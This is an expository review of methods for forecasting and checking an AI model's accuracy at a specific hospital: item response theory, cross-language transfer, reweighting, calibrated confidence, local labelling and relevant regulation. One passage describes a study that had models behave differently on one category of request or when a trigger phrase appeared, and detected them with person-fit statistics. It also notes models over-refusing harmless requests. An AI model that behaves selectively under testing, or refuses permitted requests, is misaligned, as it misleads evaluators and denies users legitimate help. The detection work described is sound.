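Truong and colleagues also hid a random 20% of the answers and tried to predict them. The average AUROC on the hidden answers was 0.83 when each AI model had one ability for all 22 datasets, and 0.87 when it had a separate ability for each dataset. They take the 0.83 as a sign that a single ability explains performance well.

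The gap of 0.04 probably understates how much the abilities differ between datasets. Truong and colleagues say that much of the predictive power comes from the difficulties of the questions, so better estimates of ability could raise the AUROC only a little. In another experiment, they predicted each AI model's ability from the amount of computing used to train it, instead of estimating it from the model's answers. They used 67 AI models for which they had that figure, and still got an AUROC of 0.82 on AI models and questions left out of the fitting. Training compute may be a good guide to ability, but the AUROC would be much the same if it weren't, because ability hardly affects it.

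A difference between general and local ability can matter a lot at a hospital with unusual cases. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1 on most medical text but 0 on the notes of a burns unit, and the unit's cases have a difficulty of 0. The forecast based on general ability is 73%, but the true score is 50%. Using a separate ability for burns notes would fix the forecast, but estimating it requires testing the model on those notes.

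A single ability more clearly fails to explain AI models' results on safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks and estimated a separate ability on each. For the 134 models with complete results, a single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, while three factors explained 77%.

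Some of the abilities were negatively correlated. AI models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Similarly, a triage tool that sends nearly everyone to the emergency department would be right about most urgent cases and wrong about most mild ones, as would a risk predictor with a very low alert threshold.

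### The same questions in other languages

Dhar and colleagues tested more directly whether a question's difficulty carries over to a new setting. They gave about 100 language models translated versions of the same questions and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. They used two benchmarks. One had 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and the other, Global MMLU, had 400 exam questions in seven languages on six subject areas, including medicine.

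They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if the questions have the same order in every language. With $m$ languages and no real agreement, $W$ averages $1/m$ rather than 0, so the table includes that figure.

| Property of the question | School maths | Global MMLU, range over subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
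| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.14 |

These values are easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of languages, which is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$. For the maths problems, this correlation is 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination, so difficulty carries over moderately well between languages and discrimination hardly at all.

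Noise in the estimates doesn't explain the poor result for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues split the AI models into two halves and estimated discrimination separately from each half, within one language. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61 on the maths problems.

They also looked for differential item functioning, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Compared with English, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the exam questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. Translation therefore changed the difficulty of some questions a lot and others very little. The share of exam questions affected ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

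On average across the six other languages, 25.9% of the medical questions shifted significantly, a smaller share than in any other subject except the humanities. The average shift was 1.44 logits, enough to raise an AI model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 81%. Since only a quarter of the questions shifted significantly despite this large average, many of the estimates must be imprecise, and part of the 1.44 is probably error. For medicine, science and technology combined, the researchers report a $W$ of 0.65 for agreement on difficulty.

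Shifts of this size would make it risky to rely on the difficulty of any single case, but a forecast of a hospital's overall score could still be useful. If the shifts are independent and go in both directions, they mostly cancel over 100 cases and leave an error of about 0.2 logits, or 4 to 5 percentage points for an AI model that gets half the cases right. The hospital would still need to know how much harder its cases are overall, and Dhar and colleagues could estimate that only because the same questions existed in both languages.

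Translation is an easier test than a change of hospital, because each translated question still corresponds to an original. Two hospitals have different patients, so A's cases have no counterpart at B. However, the study used only AI models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models may handle Swahili better, in which case the question difficulties would agree more across languages.

#### Better fit and worse transfer

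Researchers disagree about whether to let discrimination vary between questions. Truong and colleagues found that it didn't improve predictions, so they used the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight of their safety benchmarks, where the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold. Dhar and colleagues' data suggest that each choice has advantages, since the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model within every language and subject but was less useful across languages.

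Researchers tested how well two measurement models, the Rasch model and the more complex two-parameter model, transfer between languages. They used each one to pick the most informative half of the exam questions in one language, then checked whether scores on that half ranked AI models in the same order as the full test in another language. For AI models left out of the fitting, the rank correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch model and 0.78 with the two-parameter model. This is a reason for a hospital that wants to use results from elsewhere to prefer the Rasch model, even if the two-parameter model fits the original data better.

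This is only weak support for item response theory itself, however, because picking questions simply by the share of AI models that got them right worked just as well as the Rasch model, with a correlation of 0.88.

### Too few AI models, or too many alike

Exam boards calibrate questions on thousands of candidates, but AI researchers usually have between a few dozen and a couple of hundred models, and a hospital would have fewer. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of having so few models in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic question difficulties and model abilities from six language model benchmarks, generated artificial answers under 18,000 conditions, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered those values.

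The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal curve. Both conditions are likely at a hospital, which might have only ten strong products and five weak old ones as its reference AI models. Their abilities would form two clusters with nothing in between.

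The choice of software can matter more than the choice of measurement model. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that py-irt, a popular Python tool that uses one of the fast methods, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives on artificial data, and left it out of the tests on real benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues compared py-irt with a second method on their own data. The two methods agreed closely on Rasch difficulties, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was 0.13 for discriminations in the two-parameter model. A hospital that fitted the two-parameter model with each method would get almost unrelated rankings of how informative its cases are.

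Small samples also make the best-looking questions seem better than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two groups, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one group and checked their discrimination in the other. On one benchmark, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination, because many had ranked highest by luck. Adding priors raised this to 68%. A hospital that builds a short test from its most discriminating cases should expect a similar drop when it tests the next product.

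A long list of AI models can be less informative than it looks if many of them are related. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 language models on one public leaderboard derive from a small number of originals. If 30 of a hospital's 40 reference AI models are variants of the same one, they will tend to fail on the same cases. The estimated difficulties will then reflect which cases are hard for that family, and quite different cases may be hard for a product from another developer.

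Two sites can be linked only through AI models that both have run, which narrows the list further. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) puts two public leaderboards that share 22 AI models on one scale. One leaderboard recorded right and wrong answers and the other recorded the probability that the AI model gave to each option, so the study also had to combine two kinds of marks. This is a practical precedent for hospitals that mark in different ways. But both leaderboards used questions from the same exam benchmark, so they had much more in common than two hospitals would.

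### Medical exam questions

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical application. Its framework, MedIRT, covers 80 language models and uses 1,100 multiple-choice questions from three existing medical benchmarks. It has the same design as the group's test of 71 language models, with a separate two-parameter model for each medical topic.

The top five AI models ranked in the same order by average ability as by share of correct answers. Lower down, some models moved by a place or two. Such close agreement is expected when every model has answered the same questions.

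The results for single topics are less certain. On reproductive and endocrine questions, GPT-5 got slightly more right than OpenAI's Codex-mini, but Codex-mini had the higher estimated ability because GPT-5 had missed questions with higher discrimination. A buyer who trusted the ability estimate would choose Codex-mini. Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination barely survives translation, which is a reason for caution, since the questions that separate AI models well on an exam may not do so in a clinic.

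Some of the difficulty estimates were also badly wrong. The middle half of the questions had difficulties between −1.2 and 1.1, but the mean was 9.5, so a few questions must have had extremely high values. This can happen when the answers to a question barely depend on ability, because the measurement model then can't determine how difficult the question is. Estimates of topic ability can still be accurate despite a few such questions, but a forecast for a hospital whose cases resembled them would be useless.

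MedIRT helped find faulty questions. Fifteen questions had negative discrimination, meaning better AI models were more likely to get them wrong. One, on rapid prototyping, had "All of the above" as its intended answer, but the other options were too imprecise for that to be right. A hospital could check its own reference answers the same way. If the strongest AI models keep failing a case that weaker ones get right, a clinician should look at the case again before blaming the AI models.

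Luo and colleagues fitted the measurement model to all the answers and held none back to test its predictions. Their study therefore describes how 80 AI models did on one set of exam questions, but it can't show whether the estimated abilities predict anything about patients or a second set of questions.

### Forecasts for new AI models

Hospitals mostly want forecasts for new products. These are often better than any AI model in the calibration data, which makes their scores the hardest to predict. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method predicts an AI model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. One of the simplest did better than most. It takes a random sample of questions and uses a regression fitted on past AI models to predict the results on the rest.

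All the methods relied on the new AI model being similar to the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of models stronger than those in the training data, accuracy dropped markedly, and they concluded that prediction fails "just when it is most needed". In these tests, few methods beat the plain average on a random sample. The researchers' own new method did so consistently, but the gains were modest.

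If every past AI model failed a case, the Rasch model can show that the case is hard but not how hard. A much better new product will get some of those cases right, but the past models' answers can't be used to predict which ones or how many.

Other comparisons also find that it is hard to do better than a random sample. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. With 2% of the questions, the average error was 6.2 percentage points for tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory, and 8.3 for a random sample. With half of the questions, the errors were 1.3 and 1.2. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested AI models that they had left out of the calibration, and got lower errors with questions chosen by item response theory than with random ones. So careful selection seems to help most when a hospital can mark very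 few cases, provided that the new AI model resembles those used for calibration.

A related approach uses overall benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates the missing scores in a public table of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks. Two underlying dimensions captured most of the variation in scores, which again suggests that a single ability doesn't quite explain them. The method is unreliable for an AI model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table, which could well be the case for a specialist product trained on hospital notes.

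All of these methods have an easier task than they would with two hospitals' private records, because the past AI models answered the same questions that the new one will face. According to *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), existing methods typically don't work well when different AI models have answered different sets of questions. The paper proposes a method for that situation, which compares AI models using numerical summaries of the text of their answers. Hospitals might be reluctant to share these summaries, because an answer about a patient's notes usually repeats some of what the notes contain.

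### Whether measurement invariance holds

All these results assume measurement invariance, which means that an item's difficulty doesn't depend on which AI model is answering. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can take this for granted, because developers train language models on different data and tune them for different purposes. The exam benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so an AI model tuned for law gets a higher average, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has gone up. A hospital benchmark with 1,763 discharge summaries and 303 radiology reports would favour products tuned for discharge summaries in the same way.

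*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that the estimates depend on which AI models were used for calibration. A hospital may therefore need to update its difficulty estimates as the AI models on the market change.

Researchers can respond to the objection about invariance by testing whether it holds. Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend this, and note that AI models allow experiments that are impossible with people. For example, researchers can train several models on the same extra material before a test to even out differences in preparation. A hospital could do this with models whose weights it can download, but not with most commercial products.

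These tests have had mixed results so far. Dhar and colleagues found that about a third to a half of questions shifted between languages, a clear failure of invariance between settings, but most questions did not shift. Rankings of AI models may be more stable than their scores. Sühr and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which new versions of two well-known test sets changed the models' accuracy but not their order. They add that this stability depends on the models having had the same training data, and that other studies found no relation, or even a reversed one, between results on old and new test sets. Competing vendors' products rarely share training data, so a hospital can't count on a stable ranking either.

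Testing invariance between groups takes many AI models, but there is also a check for a single one. Person-fit statistics measure how surprising an AI model's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given its estimated ability. The usual version is

$$l_z=\frac{\ell-\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of the AI model's actual answers under the measurement model. An AI model that fails easy cases and passes hard ones gets a strongly negative value, even if its overall score looks normal.

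Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this statistic on AI models that they had instructed to behave with extra caution during a safety test. In some runs the instruction applied only to one category of request, or only when a certain phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary AI models, the statistic detected at least 80% of these selective cases. A hospital could use it to find a product whose errors don't fit the calibrated difficulties, and then distrust any forecast based on that product's ability.

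The statistic is much less useful when the instruction applies to every question, because the AI model's answers then mostly look like those of a model with a different ability. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the new ability estimate with an older one for the same AI model. A hospital testing a product for the first time would have to get the older estimate from another source.

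## Estimating a model's score on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can estimate how an AI model would score on its patients before checking the model's output on any of them. It takes cases already checked at another site and adjusts them using either a table of averages for its own patients or patient records without outcomes. Checking the model's output on local cases takes more work, but it is the only direct way to measure how often the model is right at that hospital.

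### Estimates from a table of averages

Suppose hospital A has checked an AI model's output on thousands of patients, but hospital B can share only summary statistics, such as its patients' average age and the share with diabetes. To estimate the model's score at B, El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, weight A's patients so that their summary statistics match B's, then calculate the score on the weighted patients.

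Write $z_i$ for the listed characteristics of patient $i$ at A and $\mu_B$ for B's averages. The weights must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i z_i=\mu_B,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

With thousands of patients and a few dozen averages, many sets of weights would match the averages. The method picks the most even set, which has the form $w_i\propto e^{\nu\cdot z_i}$, with one number in $\nu$ for each average. The estimated score is $\sum_i w_i\,m(f,x_i)$. One can also calculate an AUROC from the weighted patients.

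The averages are often reported separately for patients with and without the outcome, as in the first table of many medical papers. Someone at hospital B must already know the outcomes to calculate them, but no individual record has to leave the hospital. Separate averages also let the method adjust for a difference in prevalence.

The method works only if A has some patients of every kind that B has. The table must also capture the differences that affect the model's score, and a table of averages can leave them out. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are over 70 and half have diabetes. At A the two are unrelated, so a quarter of patients are older diabetics. At B everyone with diabetes is over 70, so half of patients are older diabetics. If the AI model is right about 60% of older diabetics and 90% of everyone else, it scores 82.5% at A and 75% at B. Because the two tables are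 identical, the method makes no adjustment to A's patients and forecasts 82.5% for B.

El-Hay and Yanover simulated this problem. AUROC fell by about 0.12 from the internal to the external data. The typical error of the estimate was 0.011 when the correlations between characteristics barely changed and 0.043 when they changed a lot.

They also tried the method on real data, with three stroke risk scores for women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The internal sample came from UK primary care, and the averages came from a published study of other databases. For one of the scores, ATRIA, the estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two of the other three, the estimate was closer to the actual AUROC than the UK result was. The UK records often miss strokes in people who died, so the researchers counted deaths as well as strokes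 in the UK data. Some of the error may come from this difference in how the outcome was defined.

*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) reported a larger test, using five US databases with 8.2 million people treated for depression and AI models that predicted five later problems, such as fractures and seizures. For most AI models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimated AUROC was closer to the actual external AUROC than the internal AUROC was. For AI models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away. Some pairs of databases gave no estimate, probably because their patients differed too much. In one database, 97% of people were 65 or older, compared with under 1% in another.

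Estimates of the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, were very accurate, but the score may have been easy to estimate. Only 0.4% of people in the largest commercial insurance database had a seizure, and when an outcome is that rare, the Brier score of any sensible AI model is close to the outcome's frequency.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on how much scores usually change. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average when AI models moved to new hospitals. For a drop of that size, an estimate with a typical error of 0.04 is no better than assuming the score stays the same. El-Hay and colleagues expect real external validation to be unavoidable eventually, and suggest using their method earlier to rule out poor candidate models.

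A single average may be enough to choose between risk equations, though not to forecast a score. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on patients at six hospitals in the US, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Predicted risks tended to be more accurate at a new hospital when its recurrence rate was closer to the development hospital's. The rank correlation between the gap in rates and the error in predicted risks was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Some correlation is inevitable, because an equation built where recurrence is common will overpredict it where it is rare. Still, a hospital that knows its own recurrence rate can use this result in minutes to pick the equation developed where the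 rate was most similar.

### Estimates from unlabelled records

If B has individual records but no outcomes, each of A's marked cases can count in proportion to how much commoner that kind of case is at B:

$$S_B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[w(x)\,m(f,x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)}.$$

This is correct if the AI model does equally well on a given kind of case at both hospitals and A has every kind of case that B has. The AI model also shouldn't have been trained on A's marked cases, a condition that *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) states.

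AI model X from the case-mix example gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right. Suppose A has marked 1,000 cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share at A | 80% | 20% |
| Share at B | 30% | 70% |
| Weight | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |
| Marked at A | 800 | 200 |
| Correct | 760 | 120 |
| Correct after weighting | 285 | 420 |

The estimate for B is 705 out of 1,000, or 70.5%, which is the true value. But it now depends mostly on 200 hard cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

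$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{800\times 0.375^2+200\times 3.5^2}\approx 390.$$

The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for X's score at A. If only 2% of A's cases had been hard, each hard case would have had a weight of 35, and the 1,000 cases would have given about as much precision as 41 unweighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that this kind of weighting can be unstable in limited samples.

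Real patients differ in dozens of ways, so nobody can look up the weights in a table. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes calculating them with a classifier that predicts each record's site, like the one Cai and colleagues use. If the samples from A and B are the same size and the classifier gives one of A's cases a 70% probability of having come from B, that case's weight is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

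This method can fail on clinical notes. A classifier that recognises B's templates can identify which hospital nearly every note came from, and then none of A's notes resembles B's. The hospital would have to compare notes on cruder features, such as specialty and length, and assume that the AI model does equally well on A's and B's notes when those features match.

#### When outcomes are known only for some patients

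Often A doesn't know all of its own outcomes either. A blood test for heart damage gives a result only for patients whose doctors ordered it, and those patients are usually sicker. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, add a second weight to correct for this. If doctors tested one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts four times. The full formula is

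$$S_B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot m(f,x)\Big],$$

where $D$ is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if not, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that doctors at A test a patient like $x$. Their final estimator combines these weights with a prediction of the AI model's error on each kind of patient, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in either part.

The researchers tested their estimator on intensive care records, moving an AI model from one US hospital to three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patients were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they knew the right answer. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the different patients, or only for the missing tests, could give a misleading forecast.

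With real outcomes, the estimates could be compared only with one another, because nobody knows what the tests that doctors never ordered would have shown. For one marker of heart strain, the unadjusted error from the first hospital was well below the error the estimator predicted for two of the other hospitals.

In a further simulation, Ulichney and Coston changed the relation between inputs and outcomes at the new site. Every estimator became more biased as the change grew. This bias is the main weakness of reweighting, and a hospital can't check whether the relation differs among its own patients without knowing their outcomes.

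#### The AI model's own confidence

Another approach uses the AI model's confidence in each answer. If that confidence is accurate, and the model is 90% sure on half of B's cases and 60% sure on the rest, it should get about 75% right. AI models tend to be overconfident, so the developer first adjusts the confidence to match actual accuracy on cases with known answers. B can then estimate the score from the model's outputs alone. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that such estimates are attractive because the correct answers are often missing or late after deployment. Without an estimate, a hospital that predicts five-year survival would have to wait five years to check its predictions.

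Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the AI model's confidence separately for each answer it can give, because the model tends to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. They tested this method on skin photographs from seven institutions and on 190 artificially distorted versions of two sets of everyday photographs. The average errors below combine all of these tests, so they are only a rough guide to the errors to expect at a hospital.

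| Measure estimated | Error with one adjustment for all answers | Error with separate adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| AUROC (× 100) | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Positive predictive value | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

The best of the separately adjusted methods estimated accuracy with an error of 2.9 percentage points. A hospital could expect a similar error from labeling a random sample of about 120 of its own cases, if the AI model is right 80% of the time. The estimates of sensitivity were much worse, with an error about as large as a hospital could expect from checking just four or five patients with the condition.

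Confidence also fails to predict accuracy when the correct answers change. If B uses a stricter definition of sepsis, the AI model's confidence will stay the same, but the model will be wrong more often.

### Marking local cases

The margin of error around a local score depends on the number of marked cases. For an AI model that gets 80% right, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{n}},$$

which is about 8 percentage points either way for 100 cases and 4 for 400. Getting down to 2 takes about 1,600.

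Estimating sensitivity for a rare condition takes far more patients, because only those with the condition count toward it. At MetroHealth, where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, finding 100 patients with sepsis takes about 4,500 encounters. If the AI model catches 60 of them, the margin of error for sensitivity is still nearly 10 percentage points. Wong and colleagues collected 103,818 encounters there in just over a year, a rate at which 4,500 take about 17 days. A hospital with 20 encounters a day would need seven and a half months.

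Positive predictive value takes less work to measure, because staff need to check only the alerts. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, MetroHealth's version of the Epic model flagged about one encounter in 20, so collecting 100 alerts would take about 2,000 encounters. The result would show how many alerts are false but not how many patients the AI model misses.

A hospital choosing between two products should run both on the same cases. If each gets about 80% of 400 cases right and they differ on 10% of them, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 3 percentage points. Testing each product on a separate set of 400 cases would increase that margin to about 5.5 points.

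Counting the cases correctly matters as much as having enough of them. Hasheminasab and colleagues had six clinicians label 200 notes from the Pakistani cancer hospital. The notes contained 284,445 labelled words and word fragments, but 80% of the data went to training, leaving about 40 notes for testing. Errors within a note tend to occur together, so the test's precision is closer to that of 40 cases than of tens of thousands. Similarly, running a language model five times on the same 100 cases still gives only 100 cases, though McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs because the answers can vary.

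Beyond some point, a more precise estimate no longer changes the decision. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) estimates how much a larger local sample would improve the choice of whether and how to use a risk predictor. In its example, the benefit rose steeply at first, but increasing the sample beyond 4,000 patients added little.

### Adding machine marks to expert marks

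Expert time is usually the limit with free text. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may be too generous or too strict. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a few expert marks to measure the grader's bias and remove it. If the machine marks $N$ answers and experts mark another $n$ that the machine has also marked, the estimate is

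$$\hat S_B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{machine}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\text{expert}_j-\text{machine}_j).$$

Suppose the grader accepts 85% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, chosen at random, it accepts 86% and the experts accept 80%. The grader's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 85% minus 6 points, or 79%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree. The experts' 200 marks alone give a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If the grader and the experts disagree on 10% of answers, using both cuts the margin to about 4.4 points, which would otherwise take about 320 expert marks. If they disagree on 30%, the margin rises to 7.6 points, and the hospital would have done better to ignore the grader. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor grader less weight.

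The cases the experts mark have to be a random sample of the patients for whom the hospital wants to estimate the model's score. Ulichney and Coston note that the basic method doesn't correct for a different patient population or for outcomes that are missing because of doctors' past decisions. Expert marks from hospital A would therefore correct for the grader's bias at A, which may differ from its bias at B.

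### Comparison with item response theory

Forecasting a model's score with item response theory requires the difficulties of hospital B's cases, and estimating those difficulties usually requires the correct answers. But once B has the correct answers, it can run the new AI model on the same cases and score its answers directly.

Marking extra yes-or-no predictions takes almost no work, so item response theory saves little there. It could be more useful when B can't yet run the product, for example before signing a contract, or for free text, where every new AI model's answers need marking again.

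A hospital can combine a forecast with a local test by treating the forecast as a prior, a starting estimate that local results then correct. In the earlier example, the forecast for AI model $f$ at B was 50%, with a standard error of about 8 points. Suppose B tests $f$ on 100 of its own cases and $f$ gets 40 right. Weighting each estimate by its precision (one over the squared standard error) gives about 43%, with a margin of error of 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 for the local test alone. With 1,000 local cases and the same 40%, the combined estimate would be 40.4%, so the forecast would barely change the result.

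That calculation treats the difficulties of B's cases as known and assumes that $f$'s ability is the same at both hospitals. If $f$'s performance typically departs from that assumption by half a logit, the standard error of the forecast rises to about 15 points, and the forecast is only as informative as about 12 marked local cases instead of 42. A prior that ignores this uncertainty can badly mislead a small hospital, which has too few results of its own to outweigh the prior.

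| Method | Data from elsewhere | Data from the hospital | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching averages | Marked cases | Summary statistics | Differences that the averages don't capture |
| Weighting records | Marked cases | Records without outcomes | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes, or patients the other site never sees |
| AI model's confidence | Marked cases, to adjust the confidence | The AI model's outputs | An AI model that is confidently wrong |
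| Item response theory | The AI model's marked answers | Difficulties of local cases | Cases that are unusually hard or easy for this AI model |
| Local marking | None | Marked cases | Too few cases, or a change after the test |
| Prediction-powered inference | None | A few expert marks and many machine marks | Expert marks that aren't from a random sample |

Reweighting and item response theory fail in different circumstances. Reweighting works for AI models X and Y, which are good at different kinds of case, because it uses each model's own results on easy and hard cases. A Rasch forecast would rank them in the wrong order at B. But reweighting needs records that show which cases are hard. If B's cases are harder for a reason that no input captures, such as a stricter reference standard, only marked answers from B will reveal it. Marked answers from reference AI models would be enough,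 provided that the stricter standard affects the new AI model in the same way.

### Silent running, thresholds and repeated tests

The most realistic local test before launch is a silent run. The hospital connects the AI model to its live records and stores the outputs without showing them to staff, then compares them with what happened to the patients. McKinney and colleagues rank this evidence as stronger than tests on old records but weaker than randomised trials.

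A test on old records can include information that wouldn't have been available when the AI model made its prediction. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis test that gives the model data on antibiotics the patient received after diagnosis. In a silent run, the model gets only what is in the record at that moment, so it doesn't get a blood count that hasn't come back yet. Staff don't see the output, so they can't change the outcome in response to it, but this also means a silent run can't test whether they would use the alerts well.

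The hospital can also use the stored outputs to set its own alert threshold, because the thresholds needed for the Epic model differed widely between health systems. It can decide how many cases it wants to catch, or how many alerts its nurses can handle, and find the threshold that fits. It should then check that threshold on later patients, because a threshold that catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases could easily catch 50% or 70% of the next group.

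A hospital needs to test a model more than once, because hospitals change their laboratories, record systems and treatment, and vendors update their products. McKinney and colleagues advise testing a locked version of a language model, so that the result applies to a known product. When the vendor replaces that version, the hospital has to test again.

Repeated tests have to be large enough to detect a decline. With 100 cases in each test, a hospital would detect a fall in the model's score from 80% to 70% less than two times in five. It would need about 290 cases in each test to detect that fall four times in five. Testing more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A hospital can check a bad result on new cases before it switches the model off.

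### Whether every hospital should test

One argument for requiring local tests everywhere is that the cheaper methods, reweighting and using the AI model's confidence, can't detect when a hospital defines the condition differently or when the same signs mean something else there. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals using the new Epic model should validate it locally, and note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

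Small hospitals may not be able to afford the case review. If a clinician needs ten minutes per case, reviewing 400 cases takes 67 hours, and a second reader doubles that. Small hospitals also have too few patients, which money can't fix. At ten encounters a day and 2.2% prevalence, a hospital would need 15 months to collect 100 sepsis cases, and by then the vendor might have replaced the AI model.

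Larger and richer hospitals test models more. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals that Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs*, about two thirds used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in a health system were more likely to have run these checks. A strict testing requirement would therefore be hardest for the hospitals that now test least. Some might give up useful tools, and others might run tests too small to be informative.

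A small test can still detect a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a hospital expects an AI model to get 80% of cases right, checks its answers on 30 randomly chosen cases, and investigates if fewer than 20 are correct. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the test will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 50%, the test will detect the drop about 95% of the time. It would detect a fall to 70% only about 27% of the time, so the hospital would need more than this test to detect moderate losses.

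That help could come from similar hospitals. Ten small hospitals that each mark 40 cases have 400 between them, enough to estimate their average score to within about 4 points. Each would keep its own records and share only its marks. The average could hide one hospital where the AI model does badly, so each hospital also has reason to run its own small check. This seems more realistic than requiring 400 cases from every hospital.

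### What rules and guidance ask for

Three prominent documents in the US and Europe cover how an AI model performs where it is used, but none requires every hospital to label its own cases before using one.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals find out how a vendor tested its tool and whether the test covered patients like theirs, and that they keep monitoring the tool in use.

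The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI models that count as medical devices. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of these devices in real use, including how to detect when it declines. The request placed no new requirements on hospitals or manufacturers.

The EU AI Act comes closest to making the place of use a legal matter. Article 10(4) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to use training and test data that take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers could meet this duty with data from similar hospitals. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to monitor them according to the developer's instructions. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties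 would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.
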